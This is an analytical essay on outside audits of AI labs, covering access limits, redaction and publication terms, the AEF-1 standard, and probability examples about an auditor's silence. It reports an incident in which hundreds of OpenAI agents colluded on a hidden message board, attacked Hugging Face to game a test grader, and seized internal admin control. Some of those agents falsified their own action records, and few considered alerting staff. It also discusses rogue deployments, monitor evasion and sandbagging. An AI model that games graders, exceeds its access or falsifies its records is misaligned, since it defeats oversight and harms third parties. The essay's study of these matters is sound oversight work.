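The arrangement produced results within a month. METR spent part of the autumn studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and saw a private version of the company's August risk report along with other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Such a specific disagreement with the host company, on a question that matters to it, counts in favour of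 the arrangement.

METR had deep access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it. Readers have even less to go on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

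Anthropic's other arrangements are less advanced. It is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter in addition to access.

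Google DeepMind has delivered much less. Google shared internal models with METR for the four-lab pilot in early 2026. Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision with the company. Charnock and colleagues name four chief executives who had backed embedded assessments by September, and none of them runs Google or Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind had apparently not announced any embedded assessors by early December.

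### Why the labs set limits

Labs have good reasons to keep some things from outsiders. Anthropic says information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. A rival could save months by learning which training methods worked. An auditor who works in the office for four months will also pick up things nobody meant to share, from overheard conversations or a diagram on a whiteboard.

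Labs can reduce the risk of leaks by controlling what assessors take out of the building. Assessors can work on company laptops that record their activity, and the lab can inspect any notes they want to take away. Courts use similar arrangements when experts have to read a company's source code in a patent case. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on the premises can even be safer than testing over the internet, where a thief who stole an evaluator's login might reach the model itself. They also suggest that a well-supervised assessor could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor.

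Assessors can remember a lab's good ideas even if the lab inspects their notes. This is probably the best reason to limit their access to training methods, but a cooling-off period addresses the problem more directly than a narrow assignment does. In American banking, certain senior examiners have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A lab could ask its assessors not to work for its competitors for a similar period. This would shrink the pool of candidates, since many people who can do this work also want the option of a job at a lab.

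Security concerns grew in the summer of 2026, when tests themselves began to cause harm. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models undergoing cybersecurity tests had reached the internet through wrongly configured test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In August, a similar failure involving one of Meta's models became public. A lab that gives outsiders a powerful model, perhaps with its safeguards lowered, therefore has to ask how securely they will contain it. The risk of a model escaping is a reason to have assessors run dangerous tests in a closed environment on the lab's premises, but a poor reason to withhold training records or interviews, because sharing those doesn't create that risk.

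Tests of live safeguards carry a smaller risk. An assessor who attacks a lab's monitoring system may set off false alarms or interrupt real work. The lab can label the assessor's traffic so staff know what caused an alert, but must then make sure the label does not change how the monitors behave.

Labs also worry about what auditors might find. An auditor could discover that a safeguard does not work as the lab has publicly claimed, and a court might later demand the auditor's records. Charnock and colleagues note that a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They think labs mostly have to accept this risk, because audits are meant to expose such problems. But while audits remain voluntary, the risk is unfair to labs that let auditors in, because they may face lawsuits and bad publicity that more secretive rivals avoid.

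Hosting assessors also takes time. Engineers set up accounts, explain unfamiliar systems and answer questions, and at OpenAI they may do this for four organisations at once. That alone makes a gradual start reasonable. Checkpoints are an easy place to begin, since a lab can offer them through the same kind of connection that customers use, and the tests can run during training without delaying it.

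Outsiders can't tell whether a company refused an auditor access to protect a real secret or to avoid embarrassment. Transluce intends to publish a list of the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If the other assessors did the same, readers could at least see whether companies mostly refused requests that involved trade secrets or those most likely to produce bad news.

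## What the inside investigations found

METR had published several investigations based on material from inside the labs before OpenAI and Apollo began arguing about access in December 2026. Three of them show what this material can reveal and how much the findings depend on who selects it.

### Whether agents could go rogue inside the labs

In May 2026 METR published the results of its four-lab pilot on rogue deployments. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the labs could start a rogue deployment and how well it could withstand security and monitoring. The findings apply to the period from 16 February to 16 March.

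METR tested the internal models the companies shared and some public ones. It also drew on system cards and published research. The only embedded work behind the report was the three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring, which an Anthropic employee had started as a separate project.

METR assessed internal agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

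METR was judging what could have happened, not reporting a rogue deployment it had caught, and "plausibly" is a low standard. The conclusion is still uncomfortable for four companies that were relying on such agents in their own work.

The report is least useful for comparing the companies. METR tried not to invite comparisons, so readers can't tell whether one company's safeguards were much worse than the others'. Participants could leave silently, so outsiders can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew. The four that stayed received a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

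### What METR and Redwood agreed to investigate

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about two months after the pilot report came out. On 29 July, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test the agents were taking had encouraged the behaviour.

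The agreement left out some of the most important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry and planned fixes. The official period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records METR and Redwood reviewed came from 7 July or later.

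### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits of about two days each, because the first batches of data were too incomplete to support firm conclusions.

On the first visit they started with about 80 transcripts (full records of what an agent thought and did) and part of the agents' message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied another 200 or so transcripts and about 1.2 million message board entries, but the full set of entries arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. This was a natural way to start, but it was likely to miss agents that had organised or supported the attack without carrying out the break-in themselves.

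During the second visit, in early August, the investigators traced messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that most of those agents were missing from their data. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30% of the activity. It then collected a much larger set of transcripts, using a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board, and invited the investigators back on 15 August. They now had about 1,300 transcripts.

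To check this set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the author of each. They traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and six more to a probable author, and found no author for one. METR concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. With one miss in 100, the true gap could still be about 5%, so "well over" is slightly too strong, but the data had clearly become far more complete.

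The extra data changed the findings as well as the investigators' confidence in them. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. They also discovered that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that had been directing much of the work. If OpenAI had stopped at the first visit, the same three people would have given the public a much poorer account of what happened.

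### An investigation that relied on a suspect

The three investigators couldn't read all the material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of free access. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

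The investigators reported problems with their analysis agents. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described an agent's deceptive conduct without making the deception clear. Sol generally adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

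Using a rival company's model would have made the analysis more independent, but OpenAI would have had to give that model access to its confidential transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand. Their counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their account of motives, which depends on interpretation rather than a simple search.

### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on Sol.

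The agents were taking a hacking test in which an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to fool the automated grader and began to work together. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. They were trying to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain.

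Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but this rarely changed what they did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others.

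At least 96 agents, about 7% of those in the data, falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were experimenting with ways to fool the grader and rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Even so, if a model can alter the record, auditors who use transcripts need a separate way to confirm what it did, such as another system's logs.

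### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August, in a technical report and a shorter post. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several chances to stop the agents before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
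- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it with the attack the next day.

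OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but the claim is about the monitoring OpenAI had in late August, after weeks of work on the problem. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and in June the responders had found the message board and let the test continue.

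The account of the missed warnings came from OpenAI, and METR and Redwood had no mandate to check it. Jackson and Ford wrongly attribute it to METR and Redwood's investigation. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its main findings, but as an adviser brought in to assist OpenAI's lawyers, not as an independent auditor. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI for the list of warnings and the explanation of why nobody acted on them.

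### What the investigators could not see

The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them it had also blocked its own researchers from using the model. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the team could not test whether the model would do the same again in a similar situation.

The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They requested data from OpenAI, which supplied it and attested that the transcripts were unredacted. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so they knew little about the weeks when agents first learned to communicate.

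The biggest gap in their findings was what happened after 13 July. By 19 July agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI, which might have made them harder to stop. In its spring pilot, METR had asked how robust a rogue deployment could become, and this part of the incident was probably the most relevant to that question. The evidence from the period they did examine was mixed. Hundreds of agents had worked together for days without permission, but most of their leaders stopped at the same moment on 12 July, apparently because some outside process ended their runs.

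METR also disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after the next incident. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, a rule that directly addresses what went wrong on 27 June.

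### The review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October review had the narrower task of judging an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Anthropic had rated it very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

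Anthropic based its case on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed) and that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm. It thought it very unlikely that a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that no one knew about. If such misalignment existed, the company thought its safeguards were somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

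Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of Anthropic's report. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had announced employee-like access for a METR team five days before the review appeared, but the three reviewers had started earlier and did not have that access.

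The investigators' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

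Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after the company commented, but did not alter their conclusions.

### How the risk can be low when the argument is inadequate

A catastrophe of this kind requires a model with harmful aims and also the ability to carry them out despite the people and safeguards around it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and a 1% chance that a misaligned model of its ability could cause a catastrophe:

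risk = 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Suppose the evidence about alignment is so poor that the 10% chance of misalignment could be anything from 1% to 30%. Misalignment could not be ruled out, but the overall risk would still be no more than 3 in 1,000 because the model is probably not capable enough to do the damage.

METR's agreement may not last. By the same arithmetic, if a later model had a 50% chance of succeeding and the chance of misalignment were still 10%, the risk would rise to 5%. An argument that depends on weak capabilities has to be replaced as models improve, and METR was saying that Anthropic did not yet have an adequate replacement.

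Even the capability estimate depends partly on alignment, since a misaligned model might deliberately do badly on capability tests. Anthropic acknowledges the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. The estimate still has some value, because a model would also have to hide its abilities in everyday work, which is harder than hiding them only in tests.

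In May, METR had reviewed an earlier Anthropic claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this claim, even after seeing some non-public material.

By November, METR had much deeper access and could measure some things for itself. It found that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). This suggests how quickly reassurance based on limited capabilities could become outdated.

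### What the labs could not have shown on their own

A lab can be believable when it publishes bad news about itself, since it has little reason to invent failures. Few people doubted OpenAI's account of the warnings it had missed. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for a large set of contractors' chats, a problem that The Next Web considered more serious than the new misalignment rating. Outsiders are still useful because a lab may disclose some failures and omit others.

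Reassuring findings need outside support much more than alarming ones do. If OpenAI alone had announced that its agents rarely tried to deceive people, many readers would have dismissed it. METR and Redwood reached that view after searching the transcripts themselves, and they explained why their search might have missed something. Anthropic's "low" rating is likewise more credible because reviewers who disliked much of its argument still thought the rating was probably right.

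Outsiders can also correct a lab's emphasis. OpenAI quoted agents that had refused to join the attack or had argued against particular tactics, and commented that some ethical boundaries "could remain active". METR reported that more than 90% of the established agents on the board took part. OpenAI's quotations are genuine, but someone who read only its post could easily think that refusal was fairly common.

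The two accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI said the search for solutions online was a primary driver of the attack. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time suggested that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the grader and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' attempts. If METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not remove the main incentive. The investigators warned that they had not checked these classifications carefully and that the motives often overlapped, so the question remains unsettled.

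It is harder to say what the labs learned. METR and Redwood's clearest contribution to OpenAI's knowledge was showing that the first selection of transcripts covered a minority of the activity. OpenAI confirmed this, and a fuller collection followed. OpenAI says their work informed its own analysis but does not list what it learned from them. Anthropic already had the examples that worried its October reviewers, so the reviewers added a second opinion on what the examples meant. In the four-company pilot, each company knew its own systems but presumably not its rivals', so only an outsider could have judged all four.

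Members of the public can check only parts of this work. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack, including traces of OpenAI's systems and stolen credentials that matched those OpenAI found. This independently confirms the break-in and who was behind it. The findings about the number of agents, their reasoning and their refusals come from OpenAI's records. Anyone can read the public version of Anthropic's argument and decide whether its claims support its conclusion, but it omits the evidence that made METR doubt the monitoring.

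There is no clear sign that anyone's past work at a lab led to any of these findings. Barnes, who once worked at OpenAI, co-wrote the October review, but it examined a different company's argument. At OpenAI, the inside knowledge that demonstrably helped came from nine current researchers, who spoke with the investigators in some depth about how the company had assembled the data and what they had noticed in the agents' behaviour.

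## What may be published, and who decides

A lab that shows auditors confidential material nearly always reads their report before the public does. The contract determines what the lab can then do to the report. OpenAI's sample terms from 2025 let it block publication by withholding its written approval. The assessors who agreed to work in its offices in late 2026 negotiated better terms, but OpenAI can still keep many of their findings private.

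### From draft to public page

Transluce set out in advance how its report will be reviewed and published. Its staff will write the report and keep editorial control. OpenAI will receive a copy before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". If Transluce objects to a request, it first raises the objection with its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the usual route fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete findings, including any material redacted from the public report.

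Transluce decides what to conclude from the evidence, but OpenAI and its parent probably have the final word on what stays confidential. OpenAI has a right to request redactions, which Transluce describes as an important restriction on its editorial control. Transluce has not said whether it could publish over OpenAI's objection, and the last appeal goes to a committee of OpenAI's parent.

Because the committee gets a copy, people with authority over OpenAI can act on findings that nobody else may read. Outsiders will not know whether those people acted unless the committee or the company discloses it.

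A lab may also want time to fix a problem before the public hears about it. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include a section on "responsible disclosure periods." The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and waits before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days and then publishes even if the flaw is still there, so the maker cannot keep it secret by failing to repair it.

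AI companies may need a longer deadline, since correcting a model's behaviour can mean retraining it and then checking that the training worked. But if the deadline were open-ended, a lab could keep a finding secret for as long as it took to fix the problem. Transluce's announcement gives no deadline for OpenAI's review of its report.

METR used a different order in its four-lab pilot. It wrote a private report for each company, each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Because a company decides which facts METR can disclose before it sees the argument METR will build from them, it is harder for the company to negotiate over the conclusions. But the company has already read its private report, so it can guess which facts could make it look bad.

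### What the four OpenAI assessors may publish

The table gives the publication terms as they stood in November 2026. "None found" means that no public rule turned up.

| Assessor | What it will publish | Limits on the content | What it may say about those limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | One report | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions; which access it requested and what OpenAI decided |
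| Apollo Research | Two reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal deployment and detectability | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence; employees' statements need confirmation | How redactions and refused confirmations affected its conclusions; which questions it could not assess |
| METR | None found | None found | None found |
| Goodfire | Lessons and findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | None found | None found |

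Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is the broadest restriction in the table. It applies even when the details are harmless, and it covers the models the public knows least about. Suppose one of OpenAI's tests works well on its released models but fails on a stronger internal model that has learned to recognise the test. Transluce could tell OpenAI and the board committee, but the public report would cover only the models on which the test worked.

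The ban harms Transluce's project less than a similar ban would harm Apollo's, though Apollo has announced none. Transluce is assessing the quality of OpenAI's tests, and many faults in those tests will also show up on released models. Apollo has to assess whether models attempted subversion during internal use, so such a ban could remove much of its second report.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a conclusion. The public might then read that one stage of training rewarded subversion without seeing any of the tasks that did so. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is valuable but will be hard to enforce. Almost everything an assessor learns inside a lab is confidential, so OpenAI will nearly always have a legitimate reason to offer, even if it also wants to hide an embarrassing finding.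 A stronger rule would require the company to name the harm that publishing each disputed passage would cause.

### When an employee is the source

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff based only on their word. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, for example, Apollo can look for independent proof, such as the monitor's logs, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, the company's formal confirmation that the statement is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

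This rule is reasonable because employees misremember things or know about only one of several systems, and an auditor who published their every remark would make mistakes. An attestation also makes the company responsible for the statement. METR and Redwood relied on OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts it gave them were unredacted.

But when Apollo requests an attestation, OpenAI also learns what someone has said. In a small team the company could often work out who said it, especially since Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with people on an approved list. An engineer who understands this may not mention the monitor. Apollo would then have nothing to ask OpenAI to confirm, and so no refusal to report.

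An auditor could reduce the danger by looking for proof first and asking for attestation only as a last resort. It could also include the sensitive question in a long list of routine ones. Neither method works well for a fact that only two people know.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors have a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. How quickly OpenAI must answer is unclear, which matters because a confirmation that arrives after the report comes out is little more useful than a refusal.

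### Meta-transparency

Meta-transparency is an auditor's right to say publicly what limits it worked under and how they affected its conclusions. Apollo Research called OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. Apollo used the right in December, when it complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work.

OpenAI's earlier contracts show why auditors had to negotiate for the right to publish. In the excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, the definition of confidential information includes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement", so a tester bound by that clause could not freely describe its own contract. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model would usually be obsolete. OpenAI deserves some credit for releasing the excerpts, since they let outsiders see the restrictions.

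Secret contract terms also make auditors harder to study. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects and judged their access and independence from visible signs, because the terms of proprietary contracts were undisclosed. A project could look independent even if its contract gave the developer a veto.

Disclosures of this kind vary a lot in usefulness. A reader learns almost nothing from "OpenAI requested redactions", since some redactions are to be expected. "OpenAI declined to provide the records for the second half of training" is much better, because a reader can see which claims now lack support. In the most useful disclosures, the reviewer also explains how the missing material affects the conclusion. METR did this in its October review of Anthropic's risk report, telling readers that the withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker.

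Transluce's right seems somewhat narrower than Apollo's. It can disclose OpenAI's restrictions if they "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions, and Transluce and OpenAI could disagree about what counts as meaningful. Transluce also plans to publish every request for access with OpenAI's answer, which partly makes up for this because it requires no such judgement.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations, on 4 December 2025. Its full title is "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". An auditor uses it to state the conditions of a particular job in a form that readers can compare with other jobs. Several clauses concern independence:

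- **Clause 2.2, control.** The "system provider", meaning the company whose AI is under evaluation, must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Clause 2.3, policy.** The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and put it into practice.
- **Clause 2.4, disclosure.** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. One item covers stakes that a competitor of the provider holds in the evaluator. Another asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

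The control clause is the strictest of these, because disclosure does not excuse a breach. An evaluator owned by OpenAI would fail the standard when evaluating OpenAI, even if it disclosed the ownership. Under the disclosure clause, readers decide for themselves how much a conflict matters. The policy clause mainly helps outsiders catch an evaluator breaking its own published rules. Transluce wrote its independence policy to be consistent with that clause.

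Early adopters of AEF-1 include SecureBio and METR, which used it in its report on the four-lab pilot. Completed checklists are easier to compare than paragraphs each auditor writes in its own format, and readers are likely to notice if an auditor leaves a question blank.

One weakness of the standard is that auditors helped to write the rules by which readers are supposed to judge them. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded the forum and chairs it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) names Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among the people who wrote AEF-1. By September 2026 they worked at Transluce, METR and SecureBio respectively. American accountants likewise wrote the rules for auditing listed companies until the scandals of the early 2000s.

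Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages yet ignores the large body of research on conflicts of interest. He says that nearly all of its 39 references concern AI and about a third are to its authors' own work. He also points out that the medical journal editors' equivalent policy is about a page long. The length is a minor fault, but neglecting the research is a serious one because medicine has decades of experience with companies that pay for studies of their own products, and AI auditors could have borrowed its rules.

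AEF-1 also cannot override a contract. An auditor can promise to fill in the checklist truthfully, but a lab that classes the terms of the audit as confidential could stop the auditor from publishing the answers. The standard therefore depends on auditors negotiating the right to disclose those terms before they start work.

### OpenAI's principles of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum published its terms for embedded assessments in an open letter on September 18, 2026. OpenAI published its own on September 22, in seven principles written by Lama Ahmad. Constantin reports that under OpenAI's principles, labs would get time before publication to fix problems the assessors find and could request redactions.

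The AI Evaluator Forum also accepts redaction, but only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in five listed areas: intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is much looser. Its phrase "other non-public information" could cover nearly everything an embedded assessor sees, including a memo with no valuable secrets. Under the forum's list, OpenAI would have had to connect each deletion to one of the five interests.

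OpenAI comes closer to the letter's standard on access to the board. The signatories want auditors to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with a company's directors, and Transluce can take its concerns directly to the board committee. This access is especially important while a lab is fixing a flaw, because a delay in telling the public is easier to defend if the directors already know.

OpenAI's principles also help define what assessors should test. A "safety claim" is a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its risks, conditions, assumptions and limits spelled out. A safety case combines such claims and must state the remaining uncertainty and risk. Precise claims make redacted reports more useful. If OpenAI publicly claims that its monitors catch a certain kind of deception at least 90% of the time, an auditor can report that the claim is false without revealing how to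 get past the monitors. If the company says only that its monitoring is robust, readers need to see much more of the evidence to understand what the auditor is disputing.

### Two reports that went through review

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its assessment of GPT-5 to 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. OpenAI has named METR's report as an example of outside work published after OpenAI had checked it for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI paid METR no fee, but it could still refuse to approve the report.

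Under the 2025 excerpts from OpenAI's standard terms, a model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the planned date of publication, and its outputs are confidential. A tester bound by those terms who thought a model too dangerous to launch could tell OpenAI but could not warn the public before the launch without permission. METR's agreement may have differed, since OpenAI published the excerpts as illustrations.

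The definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of a model. If a tester found a serious flaw in an early checkpoint and OpenAI fixed it before launch, the flawed version would never become public, and the tester would still need permission to describe it. If OpenAI refused, the public would not learn how close the company had come to releasing the flawed version, and would find it harder to tell whether the lab was getting better at preventing flaws or only at catching them late.

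OpenAI does not list the changes, if any, that METR made to the GPT-5 report after the review. A check for accuracy can be harmless or even helpful, but it can also become an argument about interpretation. OpenAI requested an edit to METR's review of its gpt-oss tests, so such reviews are not always a formality. METR could address this doubt by listing, in a short note with each report, the changes the company requested and whether METR agreed to them.

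METR already discloses developer involvement in its list of assessments. It labels the GPT-5 assessment a partnership and says three assessments of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models had "no company involvement". Anyone can download those models, so METR did not need their developers' permission to publish. It also had no access to the developers' private information.

The October 2026 report on METR's stress test of OpenAI's monitors came out heavily redacted. There is an unusually strong reason to redact such a report, because a full account would explain how to avoid detection. Future AI models could also learn from it, since they are trained on text from the internet. In March 2026 METR found a setting that weakened Anthropic's monitors, and naming it before a fix would have helped anyone who wanted to exploit it.

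A report on monitoring can still give results without revealing methods. It can state how many kinds of attack the assessors tried, how many succeeded, how serious the successes were, and whether the lab has since fixed the weaknesses. None of this would help an attacker much. If the lab removes this information as well, readers learn only that a test took place, which is not evidence that the monitors work.

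### What silence from an auditor means

Readers tend to take a published audit that reports no problems as good news. Whether they are right to do so depends on the publication terms, as a worked example shows.

Suppose auditors examine 100 AI systems, and 20 of them have a serious flaw. The audits find 70% of flaws and never raise a false alarm. They therefore find 14 flawed systems and miss 6. If the auditors publish every finding, 86 systems have no reported flaw: 80 sound ones and the 6 that the auditors missed. The chance that one of these has a flaw is:

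6 / (80 + 6) = 6/86 ≈ 7%

Now suppose the auditors cannot publish half of their findings. Seven more flawed systems look clean to the public:

(6 + 7) / (80 + 6 + 7) = 13/93 ≈ 14%

Without an audit, the chance that a system has a flaw is 20%. Under full publication, that chance falls by 13 percentage points, to 7%, for systems with no reported flaw. Under partial publication, it falls by only 6 points, to 14%, so the absence of a reported flaw is roughly half as reassuring.

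If auditors must disclose when they have withheld a finding, the seven systems with withheld findings carry a notice, so readers can distinguish them from systems where the auditor found nothing. The chance of a flaw in a system with no finding and no notice is then 6/86, or 7%, as it was under full publication. Readers also know that a system with a notice has a flaw, though they don't know the details. Labs might resist such notices because one would reveal that the auditor had found something serious.

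Real notices are less precise, because labs also redact harmless trade secrets. Suppose half of the 86 audits that found nothing carry a notice for that reason, and that the half includes 40 sound systems and 3 with missed flaws. With the 7 withheld findings, 50 systems now carry a notice:

(3 + 7) / (40 + 3 + 7) = 10/50 = 20%

For a reader who sees the notice, the chance of a flaw is back at 20%, as if nobody had audited the system. The 43 systems without a notice include 3 with flaws, so their chance remains about 7%. A vague notice therefore keeps readers from trusting silence too much, but they learn little from it about the system that carries it. If auditors can add whether the redactions affected their conclusions, readers can separate the 7 serious cases from the 43 routine ones. Apollo and Transluce have negotiated a right to do this.

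The example assumes that the withheld half of the findings is no more serious than the published half. If a lab mainly withholds the most serious findings, the 14% figure stays the same, but the flaws behind it are more dangerous. Where auditors are not allowed to publish anything, as with Transluce and OpenAI's internal-only models, the lack of published findings leaves the chance of a flaw at 20%, so Transluce's report offers no reassurance about those models.

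### The case for letting labs redact

Labs will show auditors more if they can keep some of it secret, and the public may gain as a result. Suppose 20 of 100 audited systems are flawed, and a lab that had to allow full publication would offer only shallow access, with which auditors found 30% of the flaws. They would publish 6 findings and miss 14 flawed systems, so a system with no published flaw would still have a 15% chance (14 in 94) of being flawed. If the lab opened its records in exchange for the right to redact, and auditors then found 90% of the flaws, they would find 18 and miss only 2. Even if they had to withhold half of their findings without saying so, a system with no published flaw would have a 12% chance (11 in 91) of being flawed. The lab would also learn of 18 flaws instead of 6.

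A withheld finding can also lead to a repair. In the earlier example, if the lab fixed all seven flaws that the auditors could not publish, only 6 of the 93 systems with no published finding, or about 6.5%, would still have a flaw. That is slightly lower than the risk under full publication without repairs. But the public could not know this, and a lab that expected no publicity might be slower to fix the flaws.

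Transcripts of real use can contain a customer's source code or someone's medical history, which neither the lab nor the auditor has any right to publish. The lab's reviewers can also sometimes correct honest mistakes in an audit report.

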